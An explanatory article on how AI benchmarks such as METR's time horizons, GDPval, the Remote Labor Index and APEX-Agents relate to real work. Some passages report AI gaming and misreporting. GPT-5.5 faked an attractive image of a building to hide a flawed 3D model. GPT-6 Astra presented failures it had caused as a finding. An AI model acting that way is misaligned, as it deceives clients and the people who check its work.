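| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
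|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest standard score in the December results, 81.2%, according to Faisal.

The standard figure is the right one for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize also argues that a general system should solve the games under these conditions. This is partly right, because a general system should cope with an awkward interface. But people remember their recent thoughts as they play, and the standard setup deprives the model of much of that memory. The score of 70.3% therefore probably understates how well GPT-6.2 Astra learns new rules. It also shows that the model isn't very good at keeping its own notes, which is a weakness in long tasks.

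The adapted figure is a fairer comparison with people. The extra tools contain nothing about any particular game, and memory seems to account for most of the gap. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 96.7% with these tools even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best standard result. In another adapted run, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Memorised answers can't easily explain such results. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% is good evidence that a current model, with suitable memory, can learn the rules of small unfamiliar worlds about as efficiently as people do.

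Companies could still have trained models on similar games in the roughly eight months between the launch and GPT-6.2 Astra's result. The model also used tools to reach 100%, so a product that handles memory differently might not get the same score.

The larger limitation is that the games have fixed rules and a definite goal, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. It warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove human-level general intelligence, and it kept that view when GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9%. The foundation is now preparing ARC-AGI-4, which is supposed to test whether AI can come up with new ideas. Many people find that hard too, so the choice may mean that tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI are getting harder to find, at least on a screen.

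GPT-6 Astra also shows that a model can get much better at learning new games without improving across the board. On the standard setup, OpenAI's score rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra. But TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that both models scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. GPT-6 Astra did better on long knowledge-work tasks and made up fewer facts, but it did worse at customer support for a bank, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. Benchmark scores that rise together across models released years apart can move quite differently from one model to the next.

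## How test scores relate to usable work

An employer can't tell from a benchmark percentage which jobs a model could take over. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tried to make scores easier to interpret by converting them into working time. Its time horizon measure is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it.

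### How METR calculates a time horizon

For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. When METR has no reliable human time, it usually uses an expert's estimate.

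Next, METR runs the model on each task several times and marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Success usually becomes rarer as tasks get longer, so METR fits a falling curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is one half), and *β* determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

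METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures imply a *β* of about 0.58, and the resulting curve predicts success on 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks. On this curve, the success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer instead of dropping sharply at the 50% horizon.

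The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI can work alone. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an AI's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range that includes GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

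### The latest estimates and where they become unreliable

The 50% horizon was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023. It reached about 3 hours with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026), recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

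Between 2019 and 2025, METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months. When METR enlarged its set of tasks and recalculated, it found faster recent growth, with a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

These growth rates are more trustworthy than any single horizon. If METR's testers took twice as long as they should have on every task, every horizon would be double what it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis treating the human completion times as uncertain and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

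This partly answers Witkin, who argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of human testers. A bias that affects all tasks equally doesn't change the doubling time. But the doubling time would also be wrong if the stronger testers did the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check whether they did.

The bigger difficulty is that METR can only estimate a model's time horizon if its tasks include many that the model fails. The set it used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the confidence interval around its 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. In May 2026, METR added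 a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set.

Uncertain estimates of task length make this worse. METR found that about 80% of its expert estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 20 hours might take five. The tasks with the longest listed times are also the most likely to be overestimated, because overestimating a task moves it up the list. Correcting for this might shorten the leading models' time horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a correction of zero or of 60%.

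Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. The November update adds much longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of their human completion times are estimates. The evidence therefore strongly supports enormous growth in horizons, but only weakly supports a current figure of 40 hours rather than 20.

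### What a time horizon leaves out

METR's main tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR applied the same method to other fields in 2025, horizons in mathematics were similar, but those for visual computer use, where the model works from what is on a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a two-hour horizon in software would have one of only one to three minutes in visual computer use. One of METR's main researchers attributes the difference partly to poor perception, and estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

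Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Each has clear instructions and a program that can score the result, and none requires knowing the project's history. A two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might finish it much sooner, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace two hours of an experienced employee's work.

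In November METR added tasks that depend on judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its staff score them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They have improved at designing evaluations, since METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and every model a year earlier was clearly below it. But METR has too few tasks of this kind to show a trend.

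Records from inside AI companies give some idea of how much the tidiness of test tasks matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

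In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such records to estimate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. These are 33 and 41 times shorter than the horizons he extrapolates from METR's results using Epoch AI's capability index. Part of the gap probably comes from whose time is measured. METR times people who are new to a task, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's and Google's times are for specialists, that could explain a factor of ten, leaving horizons on real work three or four times shorter than the benchmark suggests. That remaining gap is large, but at recent growth rates it amounts to well under a year of progress.

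Doubling an agent's time horizon doesn't double the amount of work people can hand over to it. An agent that needs help half as often will probably get stuck in more complicated ways, and each problem will take people longer to fix.

### The arithmetic of reliability

Small error rates add up over a long job. Suppose a job has twenty steps, each step independently succeeds 95% of the time, and one failure ruins the result. The chance of finishing the job is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance is 82%. To finish 98% of such jobs, a system would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

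An AI system is much more likely to finish a long job if it can catch its own mistakes. Suppose it notices 80% of failed steps and gets one more try at each. A step that worked 95% of the time now works 98.8% of the time, and the chance of finishing a 20-step job rises from 36% to 79%. This is one reason AI does well at programming, where an agent can run the code and see whether it works.

Accumulated bad luck doesn't explain all failures, though. If the risk of failure were the same for every minute of human work, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 93 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's estimate was 27 minutes. Some of the difference may come from the curve, because METR found that a few failures on very easy tasks can lower the 80% horizon a lot. But GPT-5 always solved a third of tasks and never solved another third, which suggests that models also lack particular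 abilities. An employer can manage missing abilities more easily than bad luck, by learning which tasks to keep away from the model.

The success rate a job requires depends on how easily someone can check the result. For example, a model might get a task that takes a person an hour right half the time. If checking takes 10 minutes and the person redoes the failures, the average time is 10 + 30 = 40 minutes, so the model saves time. If checking takes 50 minutes, the average is 80 minutes, and the person would be better off without the model.

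Suppose delegating a task saves one hour, but nobody can check the work and each undetected error takes 50 hours to fix. Delegating then saves time overall only if fewer than one task in 50 goes wrong, a success rate above 98%. METR gives the same threshold for some tasks where reliability is critical and results are hard to verify. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph based on 50% success doesn't address reliable performance at all. He is right about work of this kind, but a 50% success rate can be valuable where checking is quick.

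METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because its tests can't measure one. A model that fails 10% of the time still has about a 4% chance of passing 30 tasks in a row, so a perfect record on 30 tasks rules out a failure rate above 10% but little more. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with similar confidence takes about 300 tasks. METR estimates it would need about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths, more than its entire set of 228.

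Measuring a 99% horizon would also require tasks that are almost free of mistakes. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and METR would have to put the model's 99% horizon at zero. Lee notes that about 6.5% of the questions in the MMLU exam contain errors.

METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two trends are so similar. Their similarity is weaker evidence than it sounds, because METR derives both horizons from the same two-parameter curve rather than measuring them independently.

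### Code that passes the tests but not the reviewer

In March 2026, METR published a direct comparison of automatic scores with the judgement of people who would have to maintain the code. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model writes a change to the code, and automatic tests check whether the change solves the problem. In the projects themselves, maintainers read each proposed change and either accept it or ask for revisions.

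METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 code changes by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each change. Of these changes, 265 had passed the automatic tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to see whether the tests were too strict. The tests had rejected a valid solution for only one of the 27 problems involved.

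Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR therefore scored the models relative to that figure, so an approval rate of 34% counts as 50%. On this adjusted scale, the models' approval rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below their automatic score, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. Even allowing for disagreement among reviewers, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

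Some rejected changes were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke different parts of the program or didn't fix the problem. The approval rate barely moved between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many changes that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. The approval rate also seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but METR considers this weak evidence because the difference shrinks when the comparison includes only the leading models.

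The study has important limits. Its newest model dates from September 2025. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would usually get comments and revise. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and doesn't claim the models were incapable of passing review. The changes were also small, averaging about 17 lines in the human versions, and the maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks.

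The 50% rejection rate is therefore a poor estimate for a current model working with a reviewer. The reason for the gap between passing tests and being accepted is more lasting. Tests only establish that the code behaves correctly in the cases someone thought to include, while maintainers also care whether they can read and extend it. METR adds that the result makes it slightly less surprising that AI tools slowed developers down in its early 2025 trial.

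Training can widen this kind of gap. If a program can mark a task, a company can also use that task for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a high mark. This training doesn't reward qualities that the program doesn't mark, such as readable code. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, write that developers sometimes optimise models for benchmarks in ways that don't carry over smoothly to real use. METR writes of its own work that, to avoid any overestimate of real performance, an automatic test would have to be more realistic than the exercises AI companies build for training.

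Memorised answers seem to matter less. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon changed more, falling from 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can change the estimate.

### Why one score can mislead a firm

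Even an honest, realistic benchmark can mislead a buyer whose work differs from the test. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models this problem for organisations that choose AI systems by their public scores. Jaggedness means that a system is strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find no harder. A benchmark averages over one mix of tasks, while each firm has its own mix. Gans shows that a firm gets worse results than the benchmark predicts exactly when the system is worst at the tasks the firm uses it for most.

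Take an invented insurance company that wants to automate its paperwork:

| Task | System's error rate | Share of benchmark | Share of company's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering letters | 2% | 50% | 10% |
| Summarising reports | 5% | 30% | 20% |
| Reading handwritten forms | 30% | 20% | 70% |

The first product's error rate is 8.5% on the benchmark (1 + 1.5 + 6) but would be 22.2% at the company (0.2 + 1 + 21). A rival product that makes errors on 10% of every kind of task scores worse on the benchmark but would make fewer than half as many mistakes at this company. For a firm that mostly answers letters, the first product would be the better choice, and its error rate would be lower than on the benchmark.

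The same arithmetic applies to improvements. If the developer reduced errors on handwritten forms from 30% to 20%, the benchmark error rate would fall by 2 points and the company's by 7. A developer guided by the benchmark would undervalue that improvement. Gans concludes that providers should publish results for each category of task so buyers can apply their own weights.

The company could also give the system only the letters and reports, where its average error rate would be 4%, but that would automate just 30% of the paperwork. Jaggedness can therefore limit how much work a firm hands over even when the firm knows exactly where the system is weak. The firm also needs error rates for narrow categories, because a single figure for "reading forms" could hide uneven performance across different kinds of forms.

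### When scores understate what a model can do

These problems make AI look more useful than it is, but a test can also understate what a model can do. A score depends on both the model and its elicitation, which is the tools, prompts and computing budget that testers used to get its best performance. If these are inadequate, a low score may reflect the setup more than the model. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's standard and adapted results on ARC-AGI-3 shows how large this effect can be.

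METR saw a smaller version of this effect when it switched testing systems. On the same tasks, o3's estimated time horizon was 94 minutes with the old system and 78 with the new one, while GPT-4o's was 9.2 minutes with the old system and 6 with the new one. Both models had significantly higher success rates with the old system. METR thinks they were somewhat sensitive to the prompts and surrounding software. To limit such losses, METR first tries different setups on a small, separate set of tasks, then checks afterwards whether the model had enough computing budget.

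A single attempt can also understate what a model can do. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time and a program can recognise a correct answer, ten independent attempts will produce at least one success 97% of the time. In practice the gain is often smaller, because attempts at the same task tend to fail for the same reason. GPT-5 never solved some of the tasks near its horizon, and more attempts of the same kind would probably have achieved little on those.

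Tests may give AI agents far smaller budgets than heavy users do. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, and those at the 90th percentile used $23,000. A test that allows an agent a few dollars per task can't show what such users get for their money.

Spending more on an AI model doesn't always improve its results. METR's proposed measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which a person and an AI would achieve the same improvement. On smaller budgets the AI would achieve more than the person, and on larger ones it would achieve less. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. It let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude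 Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

The way human completion times are measured can also make AI look weaker. METR leaves out people's failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes, because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. But some failed because the task was hard, and leaving out those attempts makes the task look shorter than it is. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, the models' estimated time horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

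## Tests built from paid work and trials with workers

METR's tasks are mostly technical. Three other tests cover work that clients and employers pay for in many more fields, such as law, sales and animation. They all measure what a model can produce on its own. To find out whether AI helps the people who use it, researchers have to run trials with workers. Even when workers benefit, their employers don't always.

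### GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents

OpenAI designed *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to reflect the economy as a whole. It covers the mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay in each of the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. OpenAI hired professionals to write tasks modelled on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. Experts in the same occupation compare the model's work with a professional's without being told which is which. The experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, which isn't surprising, since they judge style and layout as well as accuracy.

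The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI used finished jobs instead. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought most of the projects from freelancers. Each project includes a brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. One freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model and five animations of a pair of earbuds. Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In 2025 the evaluators agreed 94% of the time, but agreement is easy when nearly every attempt fails. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex.

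To build *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), Mercor, which runs a marketplace for expert workers, had teams of professionals each spend five to ten days on a made-up client project. The projects produced an average of 166 files each. The AI agent has to find what it needs among these files, and most tasks require only a short written answer. A language model grades the result against about four criteria, and the agent fails the task if it misses any of them.

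*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, an Epoch AI review by Brand and Burnham (2026), covers all three tests. The table shows the top scores they found in February 2026, along with earlier and later scores.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals wrote them, modelled on their own work | Finished projects, mostly from freelancers | Professionals wrote them inside simulated projects |
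| Scope | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations | 240 projects in 23 kinds of work, mostly visual or audio | 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours (median 11.5) | Just under 2 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare AI and human work | Evaluators compare AI and human work | A language model applies a checklist |
| Top score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% | 24.0% |
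| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |
| Later score | Successor tests only | 41.3% (November 2026) | 38.5% (August 2026) |

The percentages measure different things. On GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, a model passes if its work is at least as good as a professional's. On APEX-Agents, it has to meet every criterion, and the task writers tried the tasks on leading models and then made them harder. A score of 30% therefore doesn't mean AI can do 30% of a junior banker's work.

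### How far the scores have risen

Scores have risen fastest on the Remote Labor Index. The best agent completed 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

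Some of this rise comes from better elicitation. The first agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. By July they had 24 hours and a powerful graphics processor. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, adds that a second agent played a demanding client, opening the files and sending the work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend $150 per project and the other models $50. Better conditions can't explain the whole rise, though, because Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4% after the evaluators had extended the time limit and installed more software.

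The share of projects an agent completes can also overstate its share of the pay. In 2025 the leading agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects but earned $1,720 of the $143,991 on offer, or 1.2%, because it succeeded on lower-paying jobs. The gap may have changed since then, but an agent that completes 41.3% of the projects could still earn well under 41.3% of the money.

People have to grade this test. When the Center for AI Safety tried AI judges in July, the judges scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, while its 3D model of the building remained flawed. A judge could notice this only by opening the 3D model in the right software, which current agents do badly. So a firm that buys such work from an AI may still need someone who could have done the work to check it.

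The most informative GDPval figure is still 74%, though it probably understates what today's models can do. OpenAI has moved to an internal successor with longer assignments, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, which compares models with one another rather than with people. Vellum lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 1,853 points and Claude Opus 5 at 1,824 on the second edition of that version, but an employer can't tell from the 29-point gap whether either model matches a professional.

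*Apodex 1.1* (2026) reports that the model of the same name scored 34.4% on APEX-Agents as a single agent and 38.5% as a team of agents. Other models might do better with different tools. Brand and Burnham suspected that the test's 79 ready-made tools were lowering models' scores, and *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) supports this suspicion. With every model tested, agents that could use a command line scored higher and cost less to run than agents limited to ready-made tools.

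Models were inconsistent on APEX-Agents at its launch. Vidgen and colleagues ran each model eight times on every task. GPT-5.2 solved 40% of tasks at least once, but no model solved more than 13.4% all eight times. The 40% figure matters if the user can recognise a good answer; otherwise the 13.4% figure does.

### Why a perfect score would not automate a job

Brand and Burnham argue that if models saturated all three tests, jobs would change but wouldn't disappear. Workers would hand over isolated tasks and spend more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers have begun to do. The tests can't show more than this because of what they leave out.

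GDPval omits the work of finding out what needs doing. Its tasks come with complete instructions, whereas an employee often has to work out what the boss wants and where to find the figures. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this matters by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length, removing hints such as where to look in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to infer the missing context.

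In these tests, a model also gets only one prompt and submits one result, so it can't ask the client questions or respond to comments on a draft. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require dealing with a client, such as tutoring, and jobs done in a team, such as project management.

Finally, these tests leave out the organisation around the task. A real employee has to know the company's policies and strategy, and who needs to approve what. APEX-Agents comes closest with its messy folders, but even it has no colleagues to work with. In a survey of 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, Vidgen and colleagues found that core professional activities took up only 47% of working time. Administration, meetings, messages, learning and unproductive time made up the rest. If AI did all the core work and nothing else, more than half of the working week would remain.

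GDPval's own data show how much time checking can take. On average, a professional needs 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Suppose the professional tries GPT-5 once and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes and succeeds 39% of the time, so the expected time is:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

GPT-5 works about 90 times as fast as professionals, but professionals who use it complete tasks only 1.12 times as fast as they would without it. If review time stayed the same, a model that succeeded 74% of the time would raise this speedup to about 1.8, and one that always succeeded would raise it to about 3.6. Much larger speedups would require people to review the model's work faster or skip the review.

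Leaving the work of a model like GPT-5 unchecked would be risky. When other experts reviewed the tasks on which a professional had beaten it, they rated about 3% of its failures catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. Since it failed on 61% of tasks, it failed catastrophically on nearly one task in fifty. Patwardhan and colleagues leave the cost of such mistakes out of their estimates of savings.

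### Whether the rise since February weakens the argument

Brand and Burnham already assumed that models would saturate the tests, so higher scores alone can't refute their argument. It would be much weaker if models also did well at work that includes the parts the tests leave out.

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 of its own tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to writing short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and meet the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a budget, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then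 presented these failures as an important finding about the models, a mistake that would have created work for whoever had to find it.

A month later, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none met the employee standard. These results support the argument, but they come from a handful of tasks at one research organisation. The selection of tasks also makes total failure more likely, because if researchers remove each task that AI masters, the remaining ones will always look out of reach. Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and it now partly automates that step.

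The argument is weakest for freelance work. Brand and Burnham acknowledge that a self-contained brief is more realistic there, since a freelancer often knows little about the client's business. A client who buys an animation doesn't need the person who made it to attend meetings. An AI that completes 41.3% of such projects could replace some freelancers' paid work, even if it couldn't hold a permanent job. The rise since February makes this much more plausible than it was at 4%. The rise is weaker evidence about employees, whose work seldom arrives as a complete brief.

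### Tests built from people's own questions

Hiring professionals to write tasks is expensive, and GDPval covers under 5% of US occupations. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) started from 4.5 million public conversations with chatbots. They used software to match the conversations to work activities in the O\*NET database, used language models to discard poor matches, and then picked the most relevant question from each conversation. In a sample of 50, 91% of the matches were correct.

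This produced usable tests for only 143 of O\*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities. Even an exhaustive search might have reached only 806, so people's public questions to chatbots leave most kinds of work uncovered. To fill the gap, Wan and colleagues had a language model play workers in every occupation and write questions they might ask. They estimate that these questions cost under $1,000 to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's. For the occupations in both tests, the rank correlation between models' scores on the invented questions and on GDPval averaged 0.67, so the invented questions are a fair but imperfect substitute for GDPval's.

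Tests of single replies can miss how badly a model does on longer tasks. In one such test, the open model gpt-oss-120b came first in 35 of the 37 activities that had a clear winner, ahead of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On APEX-Agents, where it had to use files and tools over many steps, it passed only 4.7% of tasks. The two tests compared it with different rivals, but that doesn't affect its pass rate.

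Wan and colleagues also estimated exposure, meaning how much time AI could save on each task in a job. Earlier methods gave a language model a list of AI abilities and asked it to rate the task. They instead had the model break the task into steps and estimate the saving on each. For a restaurant host who takes reservations, the older method estimated savings of 80 to 100%, and the newer one 0 to 25%. The newer method takes into account that a chatbot with no connection to the restaurant's system can't phone the people on the waiting list.

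By this stricter method, AI could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half of the tasks in 47% of occupations, compared with 69% by the older method. When the savings are small, the most common reason is that the task is physical. Other reasons include live interaction, privacy rules and software that the chatbot can't access.

People hardly use Claude for 79% of the tasks with substantial estimated savings. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that use lags behind potential. But a language model produced these estimates and no one timed real workers, so they may miss whatever makes the chatbot awkward to use in a job such as bookkeeping. Some workers may be using other chatbots for these tasks. The estimates can't replace a trial with workers, but they are useful for choosing where to run one.

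### Trials with and without AI

METR's first trial, in early 2025, measured working time directly. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them faster, overestimating the time it saved by about 40 percentage points.

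This design can show that AI caused the difference, because tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without it. The result applies to people who knew their projects well and used the tools of early 2025. It is weak evidence about beginners, or about anyone using the agents of late 2026.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks and the newcomers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the newcomers. METR considers the data very weak evidence about the size of any gain, because AI had become too popular for the experiment to work properly.

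Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. If a developer has nine tasks that take 5 hours with or without AI and one like this, AI reduces the total from 65 hours to 47, a saving of 28%. If the developer leaves out the last task, the trial will show no saving.

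METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Measuring time also became harder, because developers often did something else while an agent worked. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than the raw figures. That is reasonable given the developers and tasks that were missing, but the trial can't show how much larger.

Trials with assigned tasks avoid some of these problems. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers professional tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. They worked either without AI or with one of 13 language models, assigned at random. Each acceptable piece of work earned $15, and a high grade from an expert doubled the payment.

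People with AI earned 81% more base pay per minute, or 146% more with bonuses included, and their grades rose by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. AI added $1.58 a minute for analysis and writing but only $0.34 for tasks that involved several steps with other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. The $0.34 estimate was uncertain enough that the true gain could be zero. Participants had a text chatbot with few tools, so an agent that operates the software itself might do better.

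Merali gave people models of different ages and sizes to measure how model progress affects the time they take to finish tasks. Each year of progress reduced that time by 8%, and a tenfold increase in training compute reduced it by 6.3%. At 8% a year, five years of progress would reduce it by about a third. METR's time horizon, by contrast, more than tripled each year between 2019 and 2025. Longer horizons may matter little to someone with a 26-minute task, who still has to read it, explain it to the chatbot and use the answer.

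Larger models produced better work on their own, but people using them didn't hand in better work than people using smaller models. Merali suggests that people stopped improving the work once it seemed good enough. A firm that buys a stronger model may therefore gain little if its staff keep the same habits and standards.

Merali's results and METR's first trial are compatible because they cover different kinds of work. A consultant who gets an unfamiliar assignment from a researcher has no more information about it than the chatbot has. A developer who has worked on a project for years has a great deal of knowledge that the AI lacks, and may need longer to explain the problem than to fix it. Merali's experiment is therefore the better guide to short, self-contained assignments, and METR's to expert work on a familiar project.

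### From faster work to value for a firm

A worker can save time without producing much more of what the employer wants. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand. Without AI, the researcher might not have built it at all because the project hardly needed it, so the huge speedup adds little value.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI affected both the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. In response to one wording, workers estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027.

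These figures are hard to trust as a measure of what people produce, though they are better evidence of what people believe. March 2025 fell within METR's first trial, in which developers felt faster but were slower. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who like AI may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier misjudgement, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions, and METR concluded that the two whose public work it could see had both overstated the value.

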